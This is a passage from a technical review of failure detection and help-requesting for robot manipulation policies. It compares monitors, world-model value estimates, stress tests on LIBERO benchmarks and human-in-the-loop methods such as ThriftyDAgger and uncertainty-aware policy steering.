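| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 94% | 88% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 80% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
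| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 78% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Foresight's lead is clear only on the longest tasks, such as fetching two hot dogs from the fridge and cooking them in the microwave. In one such run the robot never grasped the first hot dog, and an alarm at that point would have saved thousands of steps. The accuracies are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each method at the value of α that gave it the highest accuracy. For Foresight on BEHAVIOR-1K that value was 0.20, which allows a false alarm in one out of five successful runs.

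On physical robots, Foresight's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.93 for four combinations of robot and policy. A version that scored each step separately was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.59, so much of Foresight's performance comes from using the history of the run.

Foresight uses only images and actions, so an engineer can move it from one policy to another, but the results are mixed. A detector trained on rollouts of π0.5 reached 0.94 on rollouts of a simpler policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object, picks up the next one and comes back for the first, while ACT fails after the miss. A detector trained only on ACT would classify the recovery as a failure. If a company updated its household robots to retry, a detector that had worked well before could therefore raise many false alarms.

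### How progress estimators learn

The Sentinel monitor uses GPT-4o as a progress estimator without further training. Huang and colleagues tried the same idea on their surgical tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. They gave it a description of the task and its possible failures, along with one video frame per second. With wrist-camera video, it raised alarms in 18% of the failed rollouts and 16% of the successful ones, so its alarms barely distinguished failure from success. In a task that required putting a ring over a post, it flagged 13 of 20 successes. These scenes are probably far from the model's training data, and larger models may do better in a kitchen. But the result shows that engineers have to test such a progress estimator on their own task before relying on it.

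The alternative is to train a value function on the robot's own runs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, studied one that comes with Cosmos Policy, a policy built on a video model that also predicts future images. In a successful run the training target at each moment is

value = γ^(steps remaining)

where γ is slightly below 1. In a failed run it is 0. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.90 ten steps before success and 0.37 a hundred steps before it. A value of 0.37 can therefore mean that the robot is certain to succeed in a hundred steps or that it has a 37% chance of succeeding right now. An alarm at 0.5 would go off for every successful run that was more than 69 steps from the end. Xu and colleagues use 0.5 as a fixed threshold for diagnosis, but do not assume that the value is a calibrated probability.

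Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, score short stretches of a run instead. Motus2 is a single network that proposes actions, predicts their visual consequences and rates the result. For a stretch of Δt steps that starts at step t of a successful run with T steps, the target is

r_t = Δt / (T − t)

The target for each stretch of a run is the share of the remaining work that the stretch completes. Failed runs and unrelated movements provide negative examples. In a run of 100 steps, the first ten steps have a target of 0.10, the ten steps from the halfway point have 0.20, and the last ten have 1. The value therefore rises during a successful run, and a constant alarm threshold of 0.15 would flag the first four stretches of every perfect run. Slow successful runs also get lower targets than fast ones, so a low value can indicate either slowness or failure.

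Bi and colleagues use these values to pick the best of several candidate action chunks and to improve the policy. Picking the best candidate only requires the values to be in the right order, but a failure alarm also requires their magnitudes to be accurate.

Such values may not reveal failures well. Xu and colleagues examined 225 simulated runs with drawers and doors, about half of them failures. Cosmos Policy's value three quarters of the way through each run distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.63. A person should be able to see many failures by then, so an estimator would have to do much better to give reliable warnings.

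### Predicted success after bad actions

World models learn mostly from successful runs, which creates a problem for any alarm that relies on their predictions. Suppose that in every recording where the gripper is at the rim of a bowl, it closes and the bowl rises. A network can fit these recordings perfectly by learning that bowls rise when a gripper is near the rim, without using the action. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which each situation x appears with only one action π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and has the same training error. The data therefore permit this shortcut, though the proof doesn't show that networks always take it.

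Their experiments suggest that released models often behave this way. They took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a certain point on, for example by loosening the grip, overshooting the object or letting go early. They then ran the changed actions in a simulator or on a robot to see which ones failed. On one set of LIBERO tasks, Cosmos Policy gave 79% of 484 failed action sequences a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes. They also adapted another world model, Ctrl-World, to a scene where a physical arm moved cups, using only successful runs. Its predictions looked more like success than failure for 65 of 71 failed sequences.

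The repair, CureWM, continues training a released model on a mixture of its original data, the failed sequences and the changed sequences that still succeeded. On the same LIBERO tasks, the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30%, and AUROC rose from about 0.50 to 0.74. In three more training runs, that share of failures was as high as 43%. The repaired model also misjudged more successes, with the share valued at 0.5 or lower rising from 31% to 38%.

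The improvement carried over unevenly to tasks that had supplied no failed sequences. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on one set and from 0.47 to 0.59 on another. On the long tasks of LIBERO-10 it stayed at 0.49, and the model gave 99% of successes a value of 0.5 or lower, perhaps partly because it discounts distant success. Looking only at failures would have made the model seem excellent on these tasks, because it gave a high value to just 2.5% of them.

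On the physical arm, after the model was repaired on cups, the number of failing cup sequences for which it predicted a success-like outcome fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. The repair did not clearly help with cubes. The scoring compared each prediction with recorded images of the real outcome, which a robot in use would not have in time to prevent a failure.

Better prediction also did not improve the robot's task performance. Over four sets of LIBERO tasks, the success rate was 98.7% for the released model, 96.8% after further training on the original data and 96.6% after the repair. With more varied failed sequences in the drawer and door tests, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.84, but the robot opened the drawer in 25 of 30 attempts instead of 28. Using the repaired values to select the best of several action chunks had no statistically established benefit.

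Xu and colleagues also compared training on 140 of these constructed failures with training on 140 new failures from the policy's own runs. The gap between the values of successes and failures was 0.124 after training on the constructed failures and 0.014 after training on the policy's own. The test also used constructed failures, which favours training on them. Still, the result suggests that failures reported by households are unlikely to repair a company's world model on their own, since a failed run in a home rarely comes with a successful run from the same starting point.

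The bias toward success matters much less for monitors that compare the prediction with new images. If the world model predicts that the needle will rise and the needle stays on the table, the mismatch raises the alarm. ContactGuard and Foresight are more vulnerable to the bias because they act on the prediction itself. Both reduce the risk by including failures in their training data. ContactGuard's world model is trained partly on recordings of the policy's own runs, and Foresight's predictor is trained on both successful and failed rollouts.

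### Running time and the warning a person gets

The monitors differ in how much computing each check takes and in when the alarm comes.

| Monitor | Time per check | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, uncertainty | under 0.11 s | before the drop in one example |
| Huang and colleagues, noise-based score | counted in the delay | on average 0.98 s after the failure begins |
| ContactGuard | 0.022 s | 0.5 s before the gripper closes |
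| Foresight | 0.18 s | before each new chunk; lead time not measured |
| GPT-4o in Sentinel | 14 s | after the answer arrives |

Researchers measured the first and fourth of these times on data-centre graphics processors, and ContactGuard's on a high-end desktop one. Foresight's world model has 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues name the computation it requires as a main limitation. A household robot would have to carry comparable hardware or send its camera images to a server. SAFE avoids most of this computation by reusing numbers the policy has already produced.

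None of the measured warning times is long enough for a person to look up, understand the scene and take over. Huang and colleagues' monitor detected a dropped needle an average of 0.44 seconds after the drop began. A glass dropped from a gripper 90 cm above the floor lands in 0.43 seconds. The robot therefore has to stop by itself, and the person's time to react matters only if the robot can wait safely.

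ContactGuard is useful because it stops the robot before anything has moved. A cup that the gripper has not touched will still be there in ten minutes, so a warning half a second ahead gives the person as much time as they need. Stopping in front of a boiling pan would not give them that time, because the pan would keep boiling while the robot waited.

ContactGuard cannot plan another attempt, so a person or another system must decide what to do after each stop. If its error rates held in a home, a robot that made 50 grasps a day and failed at 5% of them would stop about twice a day for a real failure and about six times for a false alarm.

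## Stress tests with changed scenes, objects and instructions

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far with the same tables, lamps and objects they had used for calibration. In a stress test, researchers fix the policy, detector and threshold in one setting. They then change the clutter, lighting, objects, layout or instruction wording, run the policy again, and count the false alarms and missed failures.

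These stress tests work only if the threshold for asking for help stays fixed. Resetting it using runs from the changed conditions shows only whether the uncertainty signal still predicts failure, and a robot arriving in a new home has no such runs to reset it with.

### Two benchmarks built from LIBERO

Many of these tests use one of two extensions of the LIBERO simulator. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) turns LIBERO's tasks into 10,030 variants by changing the object layout, camera viewpoint, arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and sensor noise. It rewords instructions with a language model, which adds distracting context or makes them harder to reason about (*See What Matters*, 2026). *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings.

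Some changes lower success rates much more than others. In tests by Zhang and colleagues for EQC, the policy π0 succeeded in 94% of standard LIBERO runs and 54% of LIBERO-Plus runs. Its success rate was 80% with altered lighting but 16% with altered camera viewpoints. Newer policies perform better under such changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the changes, succeeded in 97% of standard runs and 80% of LIBERO-Plus runs. On LIBERO-PRO, the success rates of three policies that had exceeded 90% on the standard tasks nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed slightly.

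LIBERO-PRO scores call for some caution. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of the benchmark's evaluation, so results from the original version may include some mislabeled runs.

### A threshold carried from LIBERO to LIBERO-PRO

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har set a threshold on LIBERO and keep it for LIBERO-PRO. Their detector, PFD, estimates epistemic uncertainty without training a second policy. It adds a small random change to some of the policy's weight matrices:

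ΔW = (σ/√d) · A Bᵀ

Here d is the input size of the matrix, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are random matrices with only 64 columns. The software makes four altered copies of the policy and keeps them for the whole rollout. At each planning step, the original and the copies each generate an action chunk from the same starting noise. The score is the variance among the five chunks, averaged over the last five planning steps. The robot carries out only the original's actions. If the demonstrations clearly determine the right action, small changes to the weights should barely change it. Römer and colleagues used the same idea when they tried a copy with added noise in place of a second policy.

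Lee and Har calibrated on 50 successful LIBERO rollouts for each set of ten tasks. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 49th smallest of the 50 rollouts' maximum scores. A new successful rollout in the same setting exceeds it with a probability of at most 2/51, or 3.9%. They used a constant threshold because a changed scene can change the robot's speed, and a time-varying threshold would then no longer match the stage of the task. The guarantee covers only the original scenes, so they tested changed scenes experimentally, with 500 rollouts for each of 12 combinations of task set and change. They changed positions, surroundings and objects, but not instructions.

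They also tested the detectors on a physical arm that put a cup in a box. The cup was green in all the demonstrations and calibration runs and black in all 50 test runs. The table compares PFD with two novelty scores and two scores based on repeated sampling from the unaltered policy.

| Score | AUROC, LIBERO-PRO | Balanced accuracy, LIBERO-PRO | AUROC, black cup | Balanced accuracy, black cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
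| PFD | 0.87 | 76% | 0.86 | 83% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.84 | 71% | 0.72 | 73% |
| Variance among samples | 0.81 | 71% | 0.80 | 80% |
| Novelty, random network distillation | 0.74 | 63% | 0.95 | 91% |
| Novelty, distance to nearest cluster | 0.63 | 57% | 0.82 | 73% |

PFD did best on average in simulation, though its lead over entropy in AUROC was small. Its threshold was less reliable than its ranking. On the long LIBERO-10 tasks with changed objects, PFD had an AUROC of 0.88 but a balanced accuracy of only 69%. Lee and Har do not report false alarms and missed failures separately, so it is unclear which increased.

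On the tasks about spatial relations with changed surroundings, one novelty score, the distance to the nearest cluster, had an AUROC of 0.95, the highest of the five. But its balanced accuracy was 68%, and Lee and Har mark it as having either caught fewer than 40% of failures or wrongly flagged more than 60% of successes. An engineer choosing by AUROC alone would have picked a detector that was unusable at its threshold.

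Moved objects were the hardest case. In one set of tasks, the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs, and entropy and sampling variance had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing. PFD reached 0.64. In a typical failure elsewhere in LIBERO-PRO, the robot grasped a bowl correctly and then put it down where the plate had been in the demonstrations. This suggests that sampling can miss such errors because every sample can lead to the same position from the demonstrations.

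PFD requires no training, but it does require choosing σ, which Lee and Har did using labelled failures. The best value was 0.6 for the policy in simulation and 0.1 for the same kind of policy on the physical arm. Raising σ to 0.3 on the arm lowered the AUROC to 0.40. Like a threshold, a σ tuned in one setting can therefore be useless in another.

### Adding perturbed runs to training and calibration

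If changed scenes make a detector less accurate, an engineer can add such scenes to its data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do this for SAFE, the detector that reads a policy's hidden states. They add objects that are irrelevant to the task and don't block the robot, or have ChatGPT reword the instruction in three ways without changing its meaning. Then they run the policy again and record whether it succeeds, because it may behave differently after the change.

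When choosing training runs, the researchers rejected any run whose gripper path nearly repeated one they had already kept for the same task and outcome. For π0 in simulation, they trained on 87 perturbed and 452 ordinary runs, and calibrated on 90 perturbed and 50 ordinary runs. The physical arm was a Franka with the hardware setup of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. For this arm, they used 32 perturbed and 44 ordinary runs for training, and 30 perturbed and 42 ordinary runs for calibration. In simulation, they tested each policy on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus runs. The physical tests had stronger changes than the simulated training data, including new tasks, unfamiliar objects, clutter, different lighting and other starting poses.

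They measured results with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught (recall) and the share of alarms that are real (precision):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 averaged over thresholds set with α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Detector | LIBERO, π0 | LIBERO, OpenVLA | Physical arm, π0 | Physical arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
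| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Perturbed runs in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every column, and most of the gain in F1 comes from training on the perturbed runs. But on the physical arm with π0, SAFECAST's F1 is 0.54, well below the 0.73 for a rule that always predicts failure. Even at its best setting, α = 0.9, SAFECAST reached only 0.67. The always-fail rule catches every failure, and its precision equals the share of runs that fail, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p). An F1 of 0.73 therefore means that about 58% of these test runs failed.

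F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left alone, so this does not make SAFECAST worse than a robot that always stops. When 58% of runs fail, a detector that caught half of the failures and stopped 10% of successes would be useful but would score only 0.64. The scores at strict settings are more worrying. At α = 0.05, SAFECAST's F1 on this arm was 0.24, which means it caught roughly 15% of failures, unless its alarms were less accurate than random ones. The version with perturbed runs only in training scored 0.41 and probably caught between a quarter and a third.

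Calibration data was also scarce. Only successful runs set the threshold, and SAFE had 14 for π0 on the physical arm, too few for a 5% guarantee. SAFECAST had 23, but Rajaprakash and colleagues state that perturbed runs do not restore the exchangeability that the guarantee needs.

### What the threshold meant after the change

With π0 in simulation, the F1 values also reveal the false-alarm rates, because Rajaprakash and colleagues found that the detectors caught every failure at nearly every setting. Precision is then F1/(2 − F1), and

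false-alarm rate = (failed runs / successful runs) · (1/precision − 1)

π0 failed in 35.7% of the LIBERO-Plus runs. At α = 0.1, SAFE's F1 of 0.807 gives a precision of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of about 27%. SAFECAST's 0.895 gives about 13%. At α = 0.05, the rates are about 20% and 10%. A setting that should have stopped at most one success in ten therefore stopped more than one in four after the scenes changed, and the perturbed runs removed most of the excess. Catching every failure may be partly an effect of the simulator. Failed LIBERO runs last until the time limit, which Gu and colleagues had to correct for when they tested SAFE.

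The paper also reports "ROC-AUC" values, such as 0.38 for SAFECAST on the physical arm with π0. The researchers count only the area under the part of the curve that their thresholds trace, from α = 0.1 to 0.9, while an ordinary AUROC covers false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. So 0.38 does not mean SAFECAST did worse than guessing, as it would for an ordinary AUROC. Always predicting failure scores 0.5 on an ordinary AUROC but 0 on their measure, because it gives a single point with no area under it.

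A partial area tends to be larger when the thresholds cover a wider range of false-alarm rates. Suppose detector A catches 90% of failures at every threshold, with false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Its partial area is 0.36. Detector B guesses at random, with false-alarm rates from 0 to 90%, and its partial area is 0.41. The ordinary AUROC is 0.5 for B and at least 0.9 for A.

The simulated results with π0 are an extreme case because recall was always 1, so the partial area equals the width of the range of false-alarm rates. SAFE's false-alarm rates ran from 27% to 59%, which gives its reported 0.33, and SAFECAST's ran from 13% to 58%, which gives its 0.45. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary AUROC would be at least 0.85 for SAFE and 0.93 for SAFECAST. SAFECAST is better on both measures, but the paper's significance tests use the partial areas, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors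 rank runs.

A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on perturbed physical runs had an F1 of 0.52 on the arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on physical runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues also added dimmer and brighter lighting, red, blue and marble tables, and instructions in the passive voice. Pooling all of these variations generally gave worse results than using only the extra objects and simple rewordings, so more varied data does not automatically make a detector more robust.

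### How often a good signal raises an alarm

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for internal signs that the policy was about to fail. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 runs per condition, and altered only the camera image. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%.

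Mahato and Ren recorded the activations in one of the policy's layers at every step and trained a logistic regression on them to recognise the last steps before a failure, such as a dropped object or a long stretch without progress. In failed runs with the rectangle, the detector using the best layer had an AUROC of 0.97. Disagreement among the policy's actions after small random shifts of the image was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. When they shifted the camera image instead of adding the rectangle, without retraining the detector, its AUROC fell to 0.69. A colour change caused no failures, so it could not test detection.

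The alarms were much less impressive than the AUROC. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores in runs with unaltered images, and a warning began after two consecutive steps above it. Scores from the best layer triggered an average of 3.3 warnings per unaltered run. The policy failed in 43 of 100 of these runs, so some warnings may have been justified, but a robot that stopped at every warning would rarely finish a task without help.

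This happens because the threshold is a percentile of single steps. With 3.3 warnings per run, each lasting three steps and together covering 2.6% of the time, a run has roughly 380 steps. By design, about 5% of them, or 19 steps per run, lie above the threshold. To limit the share of runs with an alarm, the engineer has to set the threshold from each run's highest score, as split conformal prediction does. The 3.3 warnings per run were also counted on the same runs that set the threshold, so new runs could have more.

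Mahato and Ren call their result retrospective because the training and test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Their automatic rules for when a failure began are also unchecked. The 0.97 therefore shows that the policy's activations contain signs of trouble in these runs, but not whether those signs would appear in new ones.

### Should an unfamiliar scene be enough to call for help?

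Zhang and colleagues argue in their EQC paper that a detector should not trigger a takeover just because a scene is unfamiliar. If the policy can cope with the scene, a takeover would only disrupt it, and many failures happen in familiar scenes. They therefore label every run by its outcome and use the detector to predict the outcome.

EQC computes its own score from how the policy generates actions. The policy learns an energy function E, which rates an action chunk in a given situation, and raises the energy of a random chunk in ten rounds. Training on demonstrations sets how much energy a chunk should still have to gain at each stage. The actual remainder is the energy still to be gained divided by the squared length of the chunk's whole path, and the score is the average difference between the actual and expected remainders. With the paper's settings, the expected remainder halfway along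 the path is 1.6, so a chunk with 1.5 left there adds a difference of 0.1, and one with 0.9 left adds 0.7. On the physical robots, the threshold for a takeover was 0.2.

On LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus combined, EQC caught 78% of failures and stopped 8.5% of successes. An earlier method, Diff-DAgger, which measures how well a policy can reconstruct its own action from a noisy version, caught 61% and stopped 10%. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold with 1,203 labelled runs drawn at random from the original tasks and all seven kinds of LIBERO-Plus change, then tested it on the rest of the same mixture. The false-alarm rate stayed near the 10% target because the test runs resembled the calibration runs, so these results do not show that a threshold carries over to new settings. The rate is also an average over the mixture and could be much higher for one kind of change.

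Tests by Römer and colleagues support EQC's criticism of novelty scores. When the camera was moved, random network distillation caught every failure but stopped 78% of successful runs, and the density score logpZO caught 99% of failures but stopped 68% of successful runs. VFD, their two-policy score, caught 90% and stopped 46%. On their physical arm, the two novelty scores stopped 60% and 51% of successful runs, while VFD stopped 13% but missed 40% of failures.

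Whether the novelty score is the wrong choice depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose a robot fails in 40 of 100 runs in a kitchen with the camera in a new place, and the error rates above apply. Random network distillation, the novelty score, would interrupt about 47 successful runs and miss no failures. VFD would interrupt about 28 and miss 4. The novelty score would therefore prevent 4 more failures but interrupt 19 more successful runs, which is worthwhile if a failure is worse than about five unnecessary interruptions. That is probably true when the robot is handling a glass dish of hot food, but not a plastic cup. This assumes that the person can prevent the failure and still responds to the alarm after dozens of false ones.

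Novelty can also be the better signal, as in Lee and Har's test with the black cup, where random network distillation clearly outperformed PFD. They suggest that novelty and failure are closely linked when there is one task and a fixed workspace. Every test run had the black cup, so its colour alone could not separate successes from failures. The score must have responded to something that happened during the runs, such as the gripper moving to a position it never reached in a successful run.

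Novelty scores can miss the changes that cause the most failures. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks where moved objects cut success to 21%, random network distillation had an AUROC of 0.60 and the cluster distance had 0.37. Moving a bowl changes only a small part of the image, while a new wall colour changes much more of it and may not reduce success.

*VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one set of classifiers to check the starting input for a shift and identify which of seven known kinds it is. A separate predictor uses this result as context when it estimates the risk of failure. A household robot built this way could report that its camera seems to have moved and still continue a task that is going well. The classifiers need examples of each kind of shift, so they might mislabel a change outside the seven or give it no label.

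### What the perturbations share with a home, and what they omit

A robot new to a home would face several of these changes. The lamps, worktop and wall colours differ, other objects surround the cup, and the person words the request in their own way. A knocked camera or a different starting pose is also realistic. SAFECAST's physical tests come closest to these conditions because they include unfamiliar objects and new tasks, and real cameras and grippers add noise.

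But in a home, most of these things change together. LIBERO-Plus sorts each variant under a single kind of change, and a detector that tolerates new lighting and new clutter separately may not tolerate both at once. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording at the same time. On five of its tasks, the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' policy fell from 63% to 33% under these combined changes. They did not test EQC's alarm there.

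A benchmark's designers also choose its mixture of changes. LIBERO-Plus balances its categories and grades tasks by how many of four existing policies succeed at them, so false-alarm rates measured on it are averages over a mixture that no household would see. A family with dim rooms and a camera that never moves would care far more about the rate for lighting changes than the overall rate.

The rewordings keep the original meaning, but people at home also give vague, mistaken or negative instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested a negative instruction, telling the robot to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate where it had learned to put it. π0's success rate fell from over 90% to about 50%. Training the detector on such runs did not generally help it recognise failures.

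LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO make their changes before the robot starts, so they don't test disturbances during a task, such as a bowl being moved. Every test here also keeps the policy and hardware the same, so none covers the wear and sensor drift that can make a threshold wrong over time.

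## Studies with people: when a robot should ask, and for what

Even a detector that stayed accurate in a new home would only estimate how likely the robot is to fail. Whether to call someone also depends on what that person could do about it, how soon, and how much the interruption would bother them. Researchers have measured some of these factors with people, mostly in short supervised sessions and sometimes with robots that navigate rather than handle objects.

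### When a request is worth making

As in Keller and colleagues' tests with a stronger policy as the helper, p is the robot's chance of success alone, s is its chance with timely help, and s − p is the gain. Let q be the chance that help arrives while it can still make a difference, V the cost of a failure, and c the cost of the request, which includes interrupting the person, waiting for them and switching control. If late help changes nothing, the robot should ask when

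q · (s − p) · V > c

Suppose a broken glass takes the household 15 minutes to clean up, and answering a request takes one minute. A glass is slipping out of the gripper and will fall within two seconds. The robot has a 10% chance of saving it alone, and a person who got there in time would have a 95% chance. But someone in the next room has only a 4% chance of getting there in time, so the expected gain from asking is 0.04 × 0.85 × 15, or about half a minute. That is less than the minute the request takes, so the robot should try to lower the glass onto the counter itself, even though it will fail nine times out of ten.

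Now suppose the robot hasn't touched the glass yet and has a 70% chance of success. It can wait, so q is 1, and the gain is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 minutes. It should ask, although failure is much less likely than in the first case.

Solving the rule for the chance of failure gives a threshold:

1 − p > (1 − s) + c/(qV)

For the glass that the robot hasn't touched, the threshold is 0.05 + 1/15, or about 12%. If the person responds in time to only half the requests, it is 18%. For a plastic cup whose fall would waste two minutes, it is 55%. The right threshold therefore differs between homes, and between objects in one home, even if the robot's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

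Each kind of help has its own s and c. A question has a lower c than a takeover of the arm, but it raises s only when the instruction is vague. In several of the methods below, a person's correction also becomes training data, so a request may prevent later ones, a benefit the formula leaves out.

### Putting a price on a question

A robot that feeds people who cannot eat unaided has its helper at the table, but asking about every bite would be tiring. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a version of the ask-or-act rule for this case. Their robot can pick up a piece of food in six ways or ask the person which way to use. It estimates the success rate of each way, with a margin of error, and compares the best with the second best:

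G = (r₂ + u₂) − (r₁ − u₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two estimated success rates, and u₁ and u₂ are their margins. G is how much the robot would lose by trusting its own ranking if both estimates were off by their full margins in the unfavourable direction. The robot asks a question when G is larger than the question's predicted workload multiplied by a scaling factor. If the estimates are 0.70 ± 0.10 and 0.60 ± 0.15, G is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The robot then asks a question if the scaled workload is 0.12, but not if recent questions have raised it to 0.20.

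To predict workload, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 89 people without, and 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. Participants did sums, transcribed video or did nothing else while a simulated robot interrupted them every one or two minutes. The robot asked them to name a food, draw a box around it or explain why an attempt had failed, and they rated the workload after each question.

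In a later trial, 19 people, including one with multiple sclerosis, used a real robot to pick up banana, carrot and cantaloupe. Task success was 26% higher than with a robot that never asked for help, and the change in users' workload was 47% lower than with one that always asked.

In the online study, the people with limitations and the therapists reported an average workload of 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small next to the spread within each group, which was almost 0.3. It still had a large effect in simulation, where a robot using the workload model from people without limitations asked 87% of the time and had an average task reward of 0.67 (1 means that every attempt succeeds). With the other group's model, the robot asked less and its reward fell to 0.34, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. A rule meant to reduce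 the workload of people with disabilities could therefore leave them with more dropped food, when some of them might prefer to answer questions.

### From watching the robot to waiting for its call

Much of the work on requests grew out of DAgger, a training method in which a partly trained policy acts and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations it reaches. DAgger switches control at random between the expert and the policy, moment by moment, which is awkward for a human expert. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the person instead watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps control until they choose to hand it back.

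Kelly and colleagues tested this method on a car weaving between stationary vehicles, where it learned faster and more stably than DAgger. The software also recorded how much an ensemble of policies disagreed each time the driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold for unsafe situations. The threshold is thus learned from the driver's judgement, but a driver who reacts late would make it too high. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. The person also has to watch all the time, which a household robot is supposed to make unnecessary.

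Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, move the decision to the software. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and it may act only if two conditions hold:

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and variance ≤ χ

Here ā is the ensemble's average action, and τ and χ are thresholds. The first condition limits how far the policy departs from the expert. The second limits disagreement within the ensemble, which is high in situations unlike the training data. The tests used a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot. Checking the first condition requires an expert action for comparison, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert as supplying one at every step. A person who is busy elsewhere can't do that, so only the disagreement condition could trigger a call to them.

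Disagreement doesn't reveal that a familiar step is difficult, such as threading a ring over a cylinder. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore add a measure of risk, which is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal. The robot calls a person if either novelty or risk is too high. It takes control back only when its own action is close to the person's and the risk has dropped below a stricter limit, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth. They define the burden on the person as

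B = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, L the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I the number of actions the person takes per intervention. On a simulated ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful training run. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, needed 3.89 interventions but only 19.8 actions. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is the smaller burden only if each switch costs more than about eight time steps. That is likely for someone who has to put down a saucepan, but less so for an operator already holding the controls.

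The person sets a budget for calls for help, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets the thresholds at the matching percentile of the situations the robot has already encountered. No engineer has to tune the thresholds, but the budget reflects how available the person is, not how often the robot fails. In an unfamiliar home, the robot would probably exceed the budget at first. As the software recomputed the thresholds from the new situations, calls would fall back towards the budget, even if the robot needed more help there than in familiar places.

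Ten people aged 18 to 37 then played a memory card game while supervising three simulated arms doing the ring task. With HG-DAgger, they instead watched the robots continuously and had no game. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger designed to switch control less often.

| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
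| Tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Participants reported more frustration and mental load with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. They found it cumbersome to follow three robots at once with HG-DAgger, and felt that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar situations. The conditions were favourable for robots asking for help, though. Participants had to respond as soon as they heard a chime, and the simulation paused until they pressed a key, so a robot could not drop a ring while it waited.

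### Act, ask a question or request a correction

When a robot using ThriftyDAgger asks for help, the person always takes over the arm. Uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), introduced in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), lets the robot choose between asking a question and requesting a takeover. It extends KnowNo's multiple-choice questions to what the arm can do.

1. The policy proposes ten movements for the next stage of the task, such as placing a cup.
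2. A world model predicts the camera images that each movement would produce. A vision-language model describes each result in words, and the software merges identical descriptions.
3. The software adds the option "none of the above", and a vision-language model gives each option a probability.
4. A conformal threshold removes the unlikely options. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the person a question and rewrites the instruction to fit the answer. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to steer the arm.

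The model tends to be overconfident in the third step, so Yuan and colleagues have it first guess what the person might mean:

P(option) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) · P(θ | instruction)

where θ is a possible intention. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the person's dominant-hand side, and all ten movements go to the right-hand hole. If the model thinks there is a 90% chance that the person is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 0.9 and "none of the above" gets 0.1. With a threshold below 0.1, both options remain, and the robot asks. If the person replies that they are left-handed, only "none of the above" should survive the next round, and the robot requests a correction.

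Calibration used 80 scenarios, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo's score uses the one the model rated highest, while UPS's score uses the one it rated lowest. UPS should therefore keep all the acceptable options, so the robot is less likely to guess a preference, as KnowNo did with the top drawer.

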